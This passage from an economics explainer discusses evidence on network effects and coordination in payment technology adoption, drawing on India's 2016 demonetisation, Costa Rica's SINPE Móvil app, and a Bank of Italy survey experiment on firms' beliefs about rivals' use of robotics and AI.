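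By the end of May 2017, average adoption had risen by about 6.5 percentage points. In a simulation without complementarities, the rise was about 3 points smaller, so the paper attributes roughly 45 per cent of the response to complementarities.

The same lock-in explains why the length of the shortage mattered. If the government had replaced the notes within a month, as it first intended, adoption would have risen by only about one point. A shortage two-thirds as deep that lasted 50% longer would have had the same total size, but in the model it raises adoption by 8.8 points, compared with 6.4 for the actual shortage. It would also have widened the differences between districts, because a shallower shortage starts adoption only where some firms already use the wallet.

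With a discount rate of about 10 per cent a year, the estimates imply an impatience ratio of about 0.05. If shocks were very small, history would have almost no effect on the outcome for players this patient. History matters in the Indian model because the supply of cash fell and recovered much faster than firms could switch, so the number of users had little time to change before the shortage ended.

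At this ratio, the weight is 51 per cent on earlier choosers and 49 per cent on later ones. These weights follow from the assumption that firms forecast correctly, but the researchers had no data on what firms expected.

Firms that compared only today's profits from cash and the wallet could also have produced a lasting rise in adoption, continued growth and a stronger response near existing users. At the estimated parameter values, such firms would prefer the wallet even in normal times once 42 per cent of firms used it. In a district that started with no users, they would reach that share in a little over three months, before cash had fully recovered, and adoption would then continue by itself. They would also adopt more readily where others already had. Actual adoption was far lower, so a model with short-sighted firms would need different parameter values, but it could still predict all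 three patterns. The Indian evidence therefore supports complementarity and inertia more clearly than it supports forward-looking choice, and the unique equilibrium is an assumption of the estimation, not a finding.

### What else could make a change last?

Behaviour can stay different after a temporary shock for several reasons. Firms may be waiting for a chance to switch back, or unwilling to pay the switching cost. They may have formed a habit, or learned that the new technology is useful. Lasting differences between places or people may also be mistaken for an effect of history. The table shows what each explanation would predict on its own.

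| Source of persistence | Do existing users stay after the shock? | Do new users keep joining? | Is the response stronger where there were more users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random delays | only until they can switch back | no | no |
| A fixed cost of adopting | yes | no | no |
| Habit | yes | no | no |
| Learning from other users | yes | yes | yes |
| Lasting differences between places | no | no | yes |
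| Complementarity with random delays | yes, if enough have joined | yes | yes |

Crouzet and colleagues show that when adoption has a fixed cost, a firm that has paid it may keep the wallet in case cash becomes scarce again, but this gives other firms no new reason to join. Continued growth in adoption therefore counts against a fixed cost as the only explanation. It also counts against habit alone, since a firm that has never used the wallet has no habit of using it. People in general did not lose their attachment to cash either, as withdrawals from cash machines returned to their old level soon after January 2017.

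Learning is harder to rule out because it predicts the same three patterns. The best evidence against it comes from firms that used the wallet before the shortage and so had little left to learn. Their transactions doubled between October 2016 and May 2017, and rose more in districts that had been short of cash. Adoption was also no stronger in districts where people shared a language or had many local Facebook connections, although news should travel faster there.

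The researchers also surveyed about 430 Indian adults who had taken up electronic payments in this period. Three-quarters said an important reason was growing use on the other side of the market, for example by shops if they were customers. Some 56 per cent mentioned the cash shortage, and 44 per cent had learned about the technology from friends or family. The respondents came from an online labour platform and may not resemble the wider population, and people do not always know why they changed their behaviour. Still, the answers suggest that learning played some part.

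Lasting differences between districts create what economists call the reflection problem. If shopkeepers in one district like new technology more than those in another, they will use the wallet more before the shock and respond more strongly to it, even if they ignore what other shopkeepers do. To get round this, Crouzet and colleagues looked at the distance from each district to the nearest of nine cities where the wallet was already common. An extra 50 kilometres reduced the rise in the value of payments by 19 per cent. Distance did not predict the use of mobile phones, bank accounts or online loans, though it might have if people near these cities were simply keener on technology. Crouzet and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test directly whether distance matters only through the number of other users.

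Age is one lasting difference that does affect adoption. Crouzet, Ghosh and colleagues show in *Demographics and Technology Diffusion* that younger Indian adults are much more likely to use mobile payments, which gives the shops that serve them more reason to accept such payments. Part of their evidence uses differences in age structure that result from past birth rates. Age and complementarity both contribute to adoption here, because a young population raises the number of users and shops respond to that number.

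The estimate of 45 per cent also depends on how soon people thought cash would be reliable again. The model assumes that the shortage had eased by 90 per cent after 90 days. If its perceived effect took 240 days to fade that much, complementarities would explain only about 25 per cent of the response. The six-month waiting time is also open to interpretation, because the researchers inferred k from the speed of adoption and did not observe when firms reconsidered their choice. They suggest that k may reflect the effort of learning to use the technology, so some of the timing friction in the model may be due to learning.

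### A payment app in Costa Rica

*Strategic Complementarities in a Dynamic Model of Technology Adoption* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2023) studies a similar technology with a different friction. The technology is SINPE Móvil, an app for sending money between individuals, which the Central Bank of Costa Rica launched in May 2015. By 2021, more than 60 per cent of adults used it.

In one model, adopting an app has a one-off cost. The benefit rises with the number of other users and with a personal factor that changes randomly over time. People with a low personal benefit wait until more others have joined, so the app spreads gradually even though everyone is free to adopt it immediately.

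Unlike the Indian model, this one has several equilibria. If too few people have the app at the start, one equilibrium is that nobody joins. The random changes in personal benefits do not reduce the equilibria to one, because they are independent across a very large population and cancel out, so the total number of users follows a predictable path, as it does when B is constant. Frankel and Pauzner's elimination works only with shocks that affect everyone together, and Alvarez and colleagues' model has none.

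Their evidence for complementarity is unusually direct. They could link every transaction to official records of each user's relatives, neighbours and colleagues. They looked at workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs and moved to firms where more or fewer people had the app. Among 1,554 workers who had already used it, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of colleagues with the app was associated with roughly 9 per cent more transactions. Those who moved to firms with fewer users made fewer transactions than before.

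Neither learning nor habit explains such a fall well, because people don't forget how an app works when they change jobs. However, workers who like the app might choose employers where it is popular. The researchers reduced this problem by controlling for wages, for how long and how much each person had used the app, and for past use at both firms.

Sending a payment involves no commitment, so expectations about later users should hardly affect it. The layoff evidence therefore isolates the strength of complementarity, which corresponds to the 5 in the running example. It doesn't measure the forward effect, which would influence the initial decision to adopt.

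Learning and lasting differences between people still help explain adoption in Costa Rica. People who joined when few of their neighbours had the app went on to use it more than later adopters and had higher wages on average. To reproduce the slow start in the data, Alvarez and colleagues had to assume that news of the app spread gradually from person to person. A later version of the paper, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), again finds sizeable complementarities and several equilibria.

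The two studies agree that people gain from each other's use of a payment technology, but they disagree about the number of equilibria because they make different assumptions about frictions and shocks. Neither tests its assumptions against the other's. The Indian evidence rules out a model with a fixed cost and no complementarity, but the Costa Rican model combines a fixed cost with complementarity and differences between people, and adoption can keep growing in that model too. One way to tell the models apart would be to look for similar places that had the same initial use and the same history of payoffs but ended up with different outcomes, which should not happen in a model with a unique equilibrium.

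International comparisons do not meet that standard. *Drivers of Digital Payment Adoption* (Argente, Gonzalez Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) reports that SINPE Móvil and Brazil's Pix reached nearly all income groups within five years, while Mexico's CoDi still has few users, most of them well off. It cites low adoption costs, coordination among providers and early publicity as reasons for the two successes. The payoffs may therefore have differed between countries, in which case these outcomes are not two equilibria of the same game.

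According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Why Cash Persists*, people across sub-Saharan Africa use mobile money to send funds to each other but return to cash in shops. Unfamiliarity cannot be the whole reason, since they already use the technology on their phones. Another possible reason is that shop payments require customers and merchants to switch together, although merchants may also have other reasons to prefer cash.

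### What firms believe about their rivals

Only one of the field studies discussed here measures beliefs. Cullen (2025) reports an experiment within a Bank of Italy survey of about 3,000 firms. The researchers asked firms how many of their competitors used artificial intelligence and robotics, then gave a randomly chosen half the correct figures. Most firms had greatly underestimated current use. Firms that received the figures also changed their expectations about competitors' future use.

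The information made firms more likely to plan to adopt robotics, but had no significant effect on their plans for artificial intelligence. The robotics result supports strategic complementarity, although it concerns plans rather than actual purchases. A firm might also take its rivals' choices as a sign that robots are profitable, and adopt them even if it gained nothing from using the same technology as its rivals.

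The experiment comes closer than the others to measuring the forward effect, because it shows that firms use what they know about the present to predict what others will do. But it cannot separate the two effects, because a firm that learns that more of its rivals have robots revises its beliefs about both X and later choosers, and either change could alter its plans. A follow-up survey could tell all firms the current figure and give only some of them reliable information about what their competitors intend to do next.
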